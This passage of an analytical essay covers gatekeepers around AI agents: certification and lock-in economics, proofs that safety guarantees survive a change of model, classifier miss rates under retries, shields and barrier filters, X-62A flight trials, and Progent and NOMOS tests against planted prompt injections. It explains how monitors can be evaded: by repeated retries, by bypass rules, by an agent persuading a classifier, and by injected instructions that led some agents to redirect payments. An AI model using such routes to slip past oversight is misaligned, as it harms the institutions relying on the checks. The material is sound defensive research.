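Certification adds a cost that doesn't depend on how hard the software is to change. An authority examines and accepts a particular version of the gatekeeper. The money already spent on certification shouldn't itself affect later decisions, but the institution can keep using the old version without paying again, while a changed version may need a new certificate.

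In the invented figures from the break-even formula, certifying a version costs 400 units. Suppose each improvement costs 5 to write and is worth 50 to the institution. Without certification, the institution would make every improvement immediately. With it, eight improvements are worth only 360 after writing costs, which is less than the cost of certification, so the institution does better to wait until it has nine. Until then, it runs a gatekeeper with known shortcomings. If one of them is a security flaw, the institution has to choose between a certified program with the flaw and a repaired program without a certificate. OpenSSL's certified cryptographic module is a well-known precedent for such delays.

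In the economic model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a high switching cost gives a supplier less reason to fix the problems a customer finds through monitoring, because the customer can do less about them. A hospital might discover that its gatekeeper wrongly refuses urgent requests, but it can't credibly threaten to leave if a replacement needs its own certificate. The paper also cites research suggesting that the cost of complying with regulation can strengthen the largest firms. If few companies can afford to certify a gatekeeper, the hospital will have few alternatives. Auditors can make matters worse if they come to serve the firms they audit, a danger the paper traces to 1986 work by the economist Jean Tirole.

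Supporters of gatekeepers reply, with good reason, that an institution that needs certification will need it with or without a gatekeeper. A certificate that covers the model is at risk whenever the model changes, which at Verint happens about once a year. The rules a gatekeeper enforces, such as a payments cap or the rated load of a power line, may stay the same for much longer. A small gatekeeper should also be cheaper to examine than a model.

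The answer is weaker if the specification has to change often. A bank that faces new kinds of fraud every few months would need new rules and possibly new certificates, even if it kept the same model.

Release dates would provide evidence on whether certification holds back improvements to gatekeepers. It wouldn't be doing so if institutions installed improvements to certified gatekeepers about as quickly as those to similar uncertified ones, or if authorities examined only what had changed and charged accordingly.

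### Profits in the neighbouring layer

The last mechanism concerns who makes money once models become interchangeable. Christensen and Michael Raynor's *The Innovator's Solution* calls this mechanism the law of conservation of attractive profits. When modularity removes the profits at one stage of an industry, an opportunity to earn them with proprietary products "will usually emerge" at a neighbouring stage.

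The reasoning depends on which part of a product still needs to improve. While performance falls short, a firm that designs the parts to suit each other can beat competitors who assemble standard parts, and customers will pay for the difference. Once performance is more than adequate, customers can mix parts from several suppliers and choose by price. Asymco's *Law of conservation of modularity* (2010) quotes Christensen's example of the relation between neighbouring layers. A developer may want to modify a platform so that an application runs better on it. If the platform's parts depend closely on each other, modifying it may be unsafe, so the application has to fit the platform.

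Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. The gatekeeper lets an institution use any of several models, so their suppliers compete on price.
2. The institution still values the work as much as before and could pay more for another part of the system.
3. The gatekeeper isn't yet good enough. The grid operator's might use cautious calculations that block many safe and profitable instructions.
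4. A supplier with better proprietary calculations lets the operator get more from the same models, and charges for it.

The third step doesn't hold for every gatekeeper. Enforcing a payments cap is simple, so a better program could hardly do it better. The law therefore predicts little profit in simple gatekeepers and more in those that must predict how a complicated system will behave.

The main evidence that lock-in moves to the gatekeeper comes from the computer industry. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) describes how firms that made almost everything themselves dominated the industry in 1980 but had nearly vanished by 2000. By then, the largest firms sponsored open platforms or participated in them. The firms that assembled personal computers tried to regain control but failed.

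*The Harness Effect* (2026) studied the harness, the software that manages an AI model's instructions, tools and records. A better harness reduced the cost of a task by more than the difference between the cheapest and most expensive models tested. At a million tasks a month, it saved $90,000. The paper warns companies against renting this layer, through which they also control their agents. However, it measured the cost of running agents, so it doesn't show that harness suppliers earn high profits.

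Carmakers provide the clearest evidence against a general rule. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) describes how, in the late 1990s, firms such as Chrysler, Fiat and Ford tried to copy the computer industry by buying large modules from suppliers, which threatened to give suppliers strategic control. By the mid-2000s, the carmakers had largely abandoned modularity but still outsourced. They kept their power because they owned the component designs, guaranteed the quality of the finished car, and were accountable to regulators and legally liable.

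An institution could protect itself in a similar way by owning the specification and staying responsible for the whole system. If the gatekeeper's supplier held the certificate and guaranteed safety, the supplier would have some of the carmakers' advantages in dealing with the institution.

The smartphone market also developed differently than Christensen expected. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* recounts that in 2012 he worried that modular competitors built around Android would push the iPhone aside, yet the iPhone remained integrated and very profitable. Even a firm in the favoured layer can lose ground. Christensen said in his 2004 talk that Intel's share of processors for entry-level computers had fallen from 90% to 30% in 18 months during the late 1990s, although its overall gross profits improved.

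There is also little systematic evidence for his wider theory. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Disruptive Innovation* that later empirical research has rarely engaged with the central ideas of his better-known theory of disruption. The conservation law is also hard to disprove, because profits may reappear either in a product's components or in a neighbouring activity. If AI models became interchangeable, the profits could go to chip makers or cloud companies instead of gatekeeper suppliers, and the law would still appear to hold.

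In *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, Baldwin (2014) argues more precisely that a firm captures value by solving a problem that limits the whole system and then controlling the solution through property rights and the boundaries of the firm. A gatekeeper that everyone needs would therefore earn its supplier little if anyone could copy it. This supports the case for open gatekeepers, whose code other firms can maintain and sell services for. Kubernetes, for example, is both widely used and open. But even if the code were open, a firm that owned the only accepted certificate or the test records behind it could still charge for those.

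Prices could eventually show whether the law holds for gatekeepers. It would fail if competition pushed model prices down towards cost and gatekeeper suppliers still couldn't raise their own prices at renewal. Higher renewal prices would be harder to interpret, because the cost of a new certificate could cause them even if every customer kept its original model.

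## When a safety guarantee survives a change of model

The proof of the payments cap holds for any agent because the gatekeeper does exact arithmetic on an accurate ledger. Many gatekeepers lack accurate data or an exact check. A grid operator's measurements contain errors, and some companies use a second AI model to judge what the first one proposes. These gatekeepers sometimes allow unsafe actions, so an institution that changes its model needs to know whether the old error rate still applies.

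*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a safety guarantee survives a change of model. The "generator" in the title is the wrapped model. The paper is a draft preprint from September, but its central proofs take only a few lines, so readers can check them.

### Why retries defeat a test of single proposals

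Suppose a gatekeeper applies a statistical test to each proposal and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. An agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50.

This can happen even if the model isn't malicious. A grid might have 50 power stations on a day when raising output at any of them would overload a line. The gatekeeper checks each station only by the meter on its own line, and each meter has a 5% chance of reading low enough to pass. At least one of the 50 probably does, and an agent that tries each station in turn will find it. Wan and colleagues' example has the same structure.

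The formula assumes that the meters err independently. If they all err together, retrying doesn't raise the risk above 5%. If no two err together, the risk is 5% times the number of tries, which reaches 100% at 20 tries. An institution that doesn't know how the errors are related can rely only on this worst case.

Software companies already run gatekeepers of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself an AI model, that reviews actions by the programming agent Claude Code. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another way. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports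 a larger test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed the other 11%. Human testers blocked only 143 of the same commands.

If each try had an independent 11% chance of passing, a dangerous command would get through within three tries 30% of the time and within 20 tries 90% of the time. The 11% isn't enough to calculate the true figures, but they are probably lower, because the agent is instructed not to work around a refusal and a classifier that flags a danger once is likely to flag it again.

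### An error rate measured on one model

Changing the model can invalidate the classifier's error rate even if the agent gets only one try. In Wan and colleagues' example, the 5% error rate applies to every unsafe proposal. But engineers who test a real classifier measure its average error rate over the proposals in their test, and another model may make different proposals.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had already passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Programs by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often, even though the ordinary tests were the same for every model.

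Replacing a model can raise the share of bad proposals among those a gatekeeper admits, even if the gatekeeper's error rates stay the same. Suppose a gatekeeper admits 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. If 900 of a model's 1,000 proposals are good, the gatekeeper admits 810 good and 5 bad, so 0.6% of what it admits is bad. If only 200 of a replacement model's 1,000 proposals are good, it admits 180 good and 40 bad, and the bad share rises to 18%.

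The 5% can change too, and may rise with a better model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that a check accepts, and reports that it rises with the model's capability on three programming benchmarks. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them get past the check. For checks that produce a score, Iyengar attributes the rise to where the passing threshold is set. Engineers could move the threshold, but they would need new tests with the new model to know where. Adding more AI judges may not help much either. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

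Good results may also come more from the model than from the gatekeeper. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with the classifier running. Without the classifier, only 0.09% succeeded, so there was almost nothing for it to stop. The same attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 6% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. A company couldn't infer from the zero success rate how well Anthropic's classifier would work with a different model.

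### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy applies the guarantee to every action the gatekeeper would admit at a given moment. An action is "viable" if it keeps the system within its specification and leaves the fallback able to take over. A gatekeeper has setwise soundness at level α if the probability that its admissible set contains any nonviable action is at most α. Retrying can't raise this probability, because the gatekeeper admits only actions from the same set, however many proposals a model makes.

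The gatekeeper doesn't have to list every proposal it would approve. The payments gatekeeper checks one payment at a time, but every payment it would release at a given ledger total stays within the cap. Problems arise when a test's errors vary from one proposal to the next.

The first half of Wan and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns a single decision. In the worst case over all possible models, the probability that the system carries out a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the admissible set contains one. These models include one that can see the true state of the plant and every measurement error.

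The proof has two steps:

1. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the set. If that proposal is nonviable, the set must have contained a nonviable action.
2. Whenever the set contains a nonviable action, some model would propose it. The worst case therefore reaches the limit in step 1.

Any guarantee of this kind that holds for every model therefore requires setwise soundness.

A gatekeeper with imperfect measurements can guarantee safety by calculating a region that contains every state the measurements can't rule out. It then allows only actions that are viable in every state in that region. As long as the true state is in the region, every action it allows is safe.

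The region has to cover all the measurements jointly. If the grid operator has 13 meters with independent errors and draws a 95% interval around each reading, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time. To guarantee 95% for all 13 together without assuming independence, the operator has to widen each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations.

The theorem's second half extends the guarantee to a period of T decisions:

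P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

- Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the calculated region at any time in the period.
- ε_t is the probability that, at decision t, the gatekeeper admits an action that isn't viable throughout the region.
- η is the probability that the engineers' safety argument for the plant and the fallback fails.

If none of these failures occurs, every action is either a viable proposal or a use of the fallback while it still works, so there is no violation. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. The formula has no term that depends on the model, so the institution can replace the model during operation, even with one an attacker controls, without changing the bound.

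The middle term, the sum of ε over all decisions, matters most for design. Suppose Γ is 1% and η is 0.1%. A gatekeeper that checks viability by a fixed calculation has ε = 0 at every decision, so the bound is 1.1% for the whole period. If it instead tests sampled outcomes, with ε = 0.1% at each decision, the sum reaches 100% after 1,000 decisions and the bound is useless. Wan and colleagues recommend that only the estimate of the plant's state be statistical.

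The second half, unlike the first, gives only a sufficient condition. A nonviable action lacks a safety argument but may still be harmless, and a system may stay within its specification for reasons its engineers never analysed. Wan and colleagues therefore don't claim that setwise soundness is necessary for safety.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, reached a similar result and tested it. They kept the same exact checker and trusted fallback while changing the source of the proposals, including six language models and programs written to break the rules. In a simulated household battery system, one of the language models broke a constraint in 98% of episodes when it acted directly. No source caused a violation when the checker screened its proposals. An attacker with full knowledge of the checker caused a violation in every episode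 when the checker was removed. The checker prevented all of these violations, but the system had to use its fallback at every step. The checker had the correct equations, as in Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft simulations, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the equations are inaccurate.

### What has to stay fixed

Like the payments proof, the theorem assumes that the model can reach the actuator only through the gatekeeper. If a model bypasses the gatekeeper for 1% of its actions and half of those are unsafe, at least 0.5% of the system's actions are unsafe, however good the gatekeeper is. Ways around a gatekeeper are common in ordinary software. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything.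 Auto mode ignores those broad rules, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them is incomplete.

The model also mustn't be able to get an unsafe action past the check by what it says. If a gatekeeper skips a test whenever the model reports high confidence, a replacement that always reports high confidence will never face that test. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to persuade it. A gatekeeper can still use information from the model if a false report can't make it admit anything unsafe. For instance, it can safely let the model narrow the admissible set. In Black-Box Simplex, an unverified controller can safely supply the recovery plan because the decision module checks the whole plan.

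An institution that changes its model must keep the same fallback or prove the new one. Whether an action is viable depends on the fallback, so a weaker fallback makes fewer actions viable. If the grid operator's fallback calls on reserve power stations and the contract for those reserves lapses, some instructions stop being viable even though nobody has changed any software. The fallback also can't be relied on to repair the gatekeeper's mistakes, because its guarantee applies only if every action the gatekeeper has allowed so far was viable.

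The calculated region must also contain the true state with the stated probability whatever the model does. Engineers often calibrate such estimates on recordings of the system in use, a method called conformal calibration. If a car's old model always kept a long distance from other traffic, the recordings contain few close approaches, and the calibration may fail with a new model that drives closer. Wan and colleagues point out that this method doesn't by itself give a guarantee for all models. Estimates that rely only on a known limit on the sensors' errors don't have this problem.

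Finally, the theorem covers only one gatekeeper. Suppose two regional gatekeepers control power stations that feed the same line, which has 10 megawatts to spare. Each allows an increase of 8 megawatts, and together they overload the line by 6. Wan and colleagues expect that the risk calculation would have to be redone for several gatekeepers on separate channels. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proves a security property for the gateway that AI agents act through, has the same restriction. Its theorem allows several computers to act as one gateway if they produce a single agreed decision, but it leaves arrangements that need a quorum of gateways to future work. This gap matters in practice because large institutions are likely to have more than one gatekeeper.

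### What the gatekeeper can't observe

A gatekeeper can easily achieve setwise soundness by admitting nothing. Wan and colleagues' Theorem 2 limits how useful a sound gatekeeper can be when its measurements are poor.

Suppose an instruction to raise a station's output is safe in situation A, where the line has room, and unsafe in situation B, where it doesn't. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of admitting something unsafe in B, and let β be the probability of refusing the instruction in A. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the gatekeeper's observations distinguish A from B. It is the largest difference in probability that any set of observations can have between the two situations, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the observations always tell them apart. Then

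α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In situation B, the gatekeeper admits the instruction with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on its observations and perhaps its own random choices, so moving from B to A can raise this probability by at most δ. The gatekeeper admits the instruction in A with probability 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If the situations are nearly indistinguishable (δ = 0.10) and false admission must stay at 5%, the gatekeeper can admit the safe instruction at most 15% of the time.

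More measurements help, but slowly if each one carries little information. Suppose the readings have independent, normally distributed errors, and the average reading differs between the two situations by only 0.02 standard deviations. By Wan and colleagues' formula, 100 readings give a δ of at most 0.10. To admit the safe instruction 95% of the time with a 5% false admission rate, the gatekeeper needs a δ of at least 0.90, which takes at least 8,100 readings. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), gives an exact requirement for a simple safety limit. The total separation must be 3.29 standard deviations, which here takes about 27,000 readings.

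The companion paper shows that a sensor's readings can be enough to distinguish two situations perfectly but not enough to certify an action, no matter how many readings are taken. Suppose an instruction is safe only if a weighted sum of the loads on two lines stays below a limit, and the operator measures only the first line. The operator can distinguish two situations with different loads on the first line, but can't establish that the sum is below the limit, because the load on the second line could be anything.

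An institution has three ways to deal with this kind of ambiguity. Engineers can show in advance that situation B never occurs, the gatekeeper can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, or the fallback can take over.

A better model can't remove the limit, because it applies to what the gatekeeper observes. A new model might work out from weather reports that the line has spare capacity, but the gatekeeper can't rely on that conclusion without giving up the guarantee. To use the extra capacity, the operator has to give the gatekeeper a trustworthy source for the same information, which means changing the gatekeeper. Critics could fairly count this as one way that gatekeepers move lock-in.

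### Simplex, barrier functions and shields

Wan and colleagues show that several older designs are special cases of their theorem. In the original Simplex, the decision module receives one proposal at a time, observes the full state of the plant, and follows a fixed rule. Γ and every ε are therefore zero, and the only remaining risk is η.

Another kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the plant's state that engineers choose to be zero or positive wherever the plant is safe. The filter allows only commands that keep the rate of change of h at or above −ch, where c is a positive constant. As the plant nears the boundary of the safe region, h gets close to zero, and the filter allows only a slower and slower approach. If the model proposes a forbidden command, the filter usually substitutes the closest allowed one.

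If a robot is moving towards a wall and can change its speed instantly, h can be its distance to the wall. With c equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 5 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. The set of allowed speeds depends on the distance and not on the model, so retries do no harm. This assumes that the filter has the correct distance. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the filter has to treat a reading of 5 metres as 4.5 and limit the speed to 4.5 metres per second.

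Shields do the same for systems with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates them with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

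A computer builds the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment tries to break the specification. It finds every state from which the controller can always prevent a violation, and the shield allows only actions that keep the tank in those states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

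Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield. One gives the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the system choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. It can also take a ranked list of actions from the system and carry out the first safe one. The second way makes it easier to change models, because the model doesn't need any information about the shield. Either way, the safety guarantee depends on an abstraction, a simplified description of the tank that must cover everything the real tank can do. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

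These shields allow no risk, which can make them too restrictive. Engineers therefore developed probabilistic versions that block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this common design gives no overall guarantee, because two actions can each pass the check and together exceed the permitted risk.

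They also prove that no shield can enforce a probability limit without restricting at least one safe model. In their example, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that leads to disaster, and the permitted probability of disaster is 50%. A model can take the dangerous action in one state and stay within the limit, but taking it in both makes disaster certain. A shield can respond only to the state the system reaches, so its rules must specify beforehand which state permits the dangerous action.

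Equally safe models are therefore not always interchangeable. A shield that allows the dangerous action only in the first state will interfere with a model that takes it only in the second. Heck and colleagues describe a way to build safe shields from logs of past actions. If the logs come from the current model, the shield may fit that model better than its successor. The safety guarantee would survive the change, but the shield might block the new model more often.

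### Which AI gatekeepers qualify

The table applies these results to common types of gatekeeper, assuming that the model cannot bypass the gatekeeper and that the fallback stays the same.

| Gatekeeper | Does the guarantee survive a change of model? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit calculated from trusted records | Yes | Accurate records |
| Simplex, barrier filter or classical shield | Yes | A correct description of the plant and adequate measurements |
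| Proof checker | Yes | A theorem that expresses what the institution wants |
| Shield that limits the added risk of each action | There is no overall guarantee to preserve | Tests of the whole system |
| Software tests | No | Tests that happen to catch the new model's errors |
| Learned classifier or AI judge | No | New measurements with each model |

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their findings, because a checker's acceptance guarantees that the proof is correct. A model can therefore submit a million attempts without increasing the risk that the checker accepts an incorrect proof.

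Even the exact gatekeepers need accurate inputs, as the payments gatekeeper needs an accurate ledger. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written workflows, but leaves others to establish that the observations the system accepts match the physical world. Engineers also have to write suitable constraints for each application, although they don't have to repeat this work when the model changes.

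Zhou and colleagues explain why an accurate score isn't enough for a learned classifier to qualify. Suppose an action is safe if its true score is at least 0.80, and the classifier's estimate is always within 0.05 of the true score. An unsafe action with a true score of 0.78 could get an estimate of 0.82 and pass. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would block every unsafe action, but only if the maximum error holds for every possible proposal, and tests of a language model give only an average over the examples tried.

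Zhou and colleagues use a learned component only to decide whether a safe plan is good enough to carry out. If the component is wrong, the system wastes money but doesn't break a constraint. Institutions could divide the work similarly. Anthropic has a category of actions that Claude Code's classifier should never approve, such as sending private code to outsiders, but the classifier still has to recognise them. A company could add a network rule that allows connections only to a short list of addresses. If the company then changed the agent, the rule would still hold, and the company would have to retest the classifier only for the harm an agent could do through those addresses.

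## Whether the system still performs after a change of model

According to Wan and colleagues' theorem, a new model behind a sound gatekeeper can affect only how well the system performs. That effect can be large. Under attack, Zhou and colleagues' battery system stayed safe but ran on its fallback at every step. An institution whose new model led to the same result would be safe but get no useful work from the model. A replacement has to do the old model's job, and the gatekeeper has to accept enough of its proposals that the fallback seldom takes over.

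### Two programmes' agents in one fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. In 2022, it received more computing power so that machine learning models could fly it, but its system of "safety trips" did not change. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

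The trips work like the decision module in Simplex, with a person as the last part of the fallback. The Air Current calls the system "proven", which most likely means proven in flight, so it may not be mathematically verified.

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents from two programmes flew the aircraft on 12 test flights. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while agents from the programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew dogfights against simulated opponents. The laboratory reports that engineers switched from one programme's software to the other's in minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours of each other. An official from the laboratory's programme said his team could also fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. He said the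 design of the safety trips was key to this.

DARPA's programme went on to change its agents much more. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights. The programme ended with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. During these dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic trips fired, which would be a better measure of how much the gatekeeper interfered.

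These flights are good evidence that engineers can change an agent quickly when they trust the system around it, but weaker evidence that one agent can replace another. The two programmes' agents did different jobs, so neither could have taken over the other's work. The repeated updates to a single agent are closer to a replacement, but the announcements don't compare the versions' results. The organisations that ran the tests wrote most of the published accounts, and they have not published what a change of agent cost.

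Flights in 2026 added new suppliers. The Aviationist reports that Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, announced in February that one of its own agents had controlled the X-62A for the first time. Test pilot students flew the aircraft through more than 100 test points in a missile-evasion scenario, and Lockheed's engineers sent it updates within hours. In April, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 such intercepts over eight flights but does not give the number of attempts. In a parallel programme, the test pilot school installed an agent from a third party. DARPA has since moved beyond the X-62A. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from a group of ordinary fighters converted for the purpose.

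Integrating and ground-testing the agents for the April intercepts took three months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the Air Force credits the aircraft's modular design for this speed. The switch reported in 2022 took only minutes because engineers had already integrated and tested those agents, while the three months went to bringing in new agents and a new source of data. An institution whose supplier retires a model faces the longer delay unless it has already integrated and tested a second model, and keeping that spare ready also costs money.

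Critics of gatekeepers can also cite this case. The aircraft had many agents in a short time, but it kept one set of safety trips for more than two decades. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that "we left those alone, which is hugely important". This might be lock-in, if the school wanted different trips but earning the same trust in them would have taken too much effort. It might also be good design, because the stresses an F-16 can withstand don't depend on which agent is flying it. The published facts fit both explanations.

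The April tests suggest a way to tighten the mission rules without changing the old system. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes the school's test, on the aircraft's mission computer, of "enhanced safety rules" that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the user. If the original trips remain in place underneath, users can add stricter rules on top. They can't loosen the rules this way, because a second check can't permit anything that the first one forbids.

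The human fallback makes the case hard to apply elsewhere. Gray said every test flight carried no more risk than ordinary F-16 flying, but a trained pilot sat in the aircraft ready to take over. A company that makes thousands of payments a day can't assign a clerk to watch each one. If its fallback only holds payments until the next day, every unnecessary refusal delays real work.

### Agents that learn to rely on a filter

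Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding good results. Developers may leave a safety filter on during training to keep the agent from damaging equipment. Because the filter keeps the agent within the limits, the agent may never learn to stay within them by itself. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens.

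Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks. In the simplest, the agent kept a pendulum upright. In the other two, it docked one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The moving spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to get within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The researchers trained ten agents in each of 88 set-ups, each from a different random starting point, and tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

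The table gives the average results for two-dimensional docking with one of the four types of filter and PPO, a common learning algorithm.

| How the agents trained | Success with filter on | Success with filter off | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 of 629 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 91% | 93% | 0.6 of 709 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 of 483 |
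| Filter, penalty whenever it intervened | 73% | 46% | 108 of 605 |

The agents in the third row had become dependent on the filter, docking 92% of the time with it but only 34% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" learn to depend on a filter, and that the random starting point affects which ones do. The pendulum agents in the corresponding test succeeded every time with or without the filter. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the filter and a penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it.

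An agent's dependence on its filter makes the filter harder to remove, though it doesn't make the agent harder to replace. It may also make the filter harder to exchange for another design, but this is an inference, because Hamilton and colleagues switched filters on and off without exchanging them. An institution that trains several agents behind one gatekeeper might have to retrain them all if it changed the gatekeeper. This would add to the burden that critics expect from frozen design rules.

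The agents in the first two rows are closer to a replacement model from an outside supplier, because they trained without the filter. Those that had learned to respect the limits performed almost equally well with the filter on or off. The full results contain eight such comparisons for PPO, covering two docking tasks and four types of filter. In seven of them, turning on the filter changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

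In the eighth, success fell from 80% to 3%. That filter intervened at every step, so the agent never controlled the spacecraft. The other agents tested with this filter also succeeded about 3% of the time, however they had trained, which shows that a bad enough filter can make models interchangeable by making them all fail.

Counting interventions wouldn't always have revealed the problem. Another type of filter, which made the smallest correction that would keep the spacecraft safe, intervened on 135 of 794 steps in one set-up, yet success was 68% with the filter and 69% without it. An institution testing a replacement should therefore measure how much work the system completes as well as how often the gatekeeper intervenes.

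The experiment used small neural networks in simulations, and its results also depended on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with a second algorithm, SAC, almost never docked in any set-up. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values that the tasks' designers had chosen for PPO.

Later work has found a similar benefit from training with a filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to decide both what command to send and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits are better because they reduce communication. Without the filter, the best agents' average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds when balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers removed the filter's interventions and the associated training penalty together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

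Companies that buy a general language model don't usually train it behind their own gatekeeper, so this kind of dependence probably won't affect them much unless they fine-tune the model on the gatekeeper's past decisions.

### Language-model agents behind one policy

Several research groups have put one set of fixed rules around agents built on different language models. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that checks every tool call, the command an agent uses to act on other software. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The layer blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an explanation, so the agent can try to finish the task another way.

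The Progent paper reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's inbox. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

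Shi and colleagues then changed the agent's model and kept the rest of the system the same. When there was no attack, each model completed as many tasks with Progent as without it, or marginally fewer. Under attack, the agents completed more tasks with Progent. It helped even two models that already resisted most attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. These results support interchangeability for the tasks in the benchmark, but they compare each model with and without Progent rather than with other models. A weaker model would still complete fewer tasks than a stronger one.

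Progent also contains a second language model, which writes the initial rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and the others need approval. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request in the main tests.

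The model that writes the rules can therefore affect both safety and usefulness. Shi and colleagues tested different models in this role while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time with the best model and less than 5% of the time with every model. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every requested expansion. An institution using Progent has two models to replace, the agent and the rule writer. Changing the agent leaves the checking procedure intact, but changing the rule writer can produce different rules for the same task. Rules that a person has approved in advance avoid this problem but adapt less well to each task.

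Switching to a new agent product can also let some actions bypass the rules. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, without any changes to the agent. But the proxy can't check tools built into the agent itself, so if the new product has more of these, some actions may no longer pass through the gatekeeper.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into rules for tool calls and verifies those rules before an agent uses them. With both models tested, Gemma and Llama, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, across 240 banking tests where an agent tried to make one. But some agents took a payment the attacker had requested and redirected it to someone the user had paid before. This happened in 2.8% of the banking tests with one model and 7.9% with the other.

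The payments company faced a similar problem with forged invoices. The rule against paying an unknown account works with any model, but whether an agent misdirects money to a familiar account depends on the model. An institution can accept this risk, test each new model for it, or make the rule stricter. A stricter rule, such as blocking all payments the user hasn't explicitly requested, will also block some that the user would have wanted.

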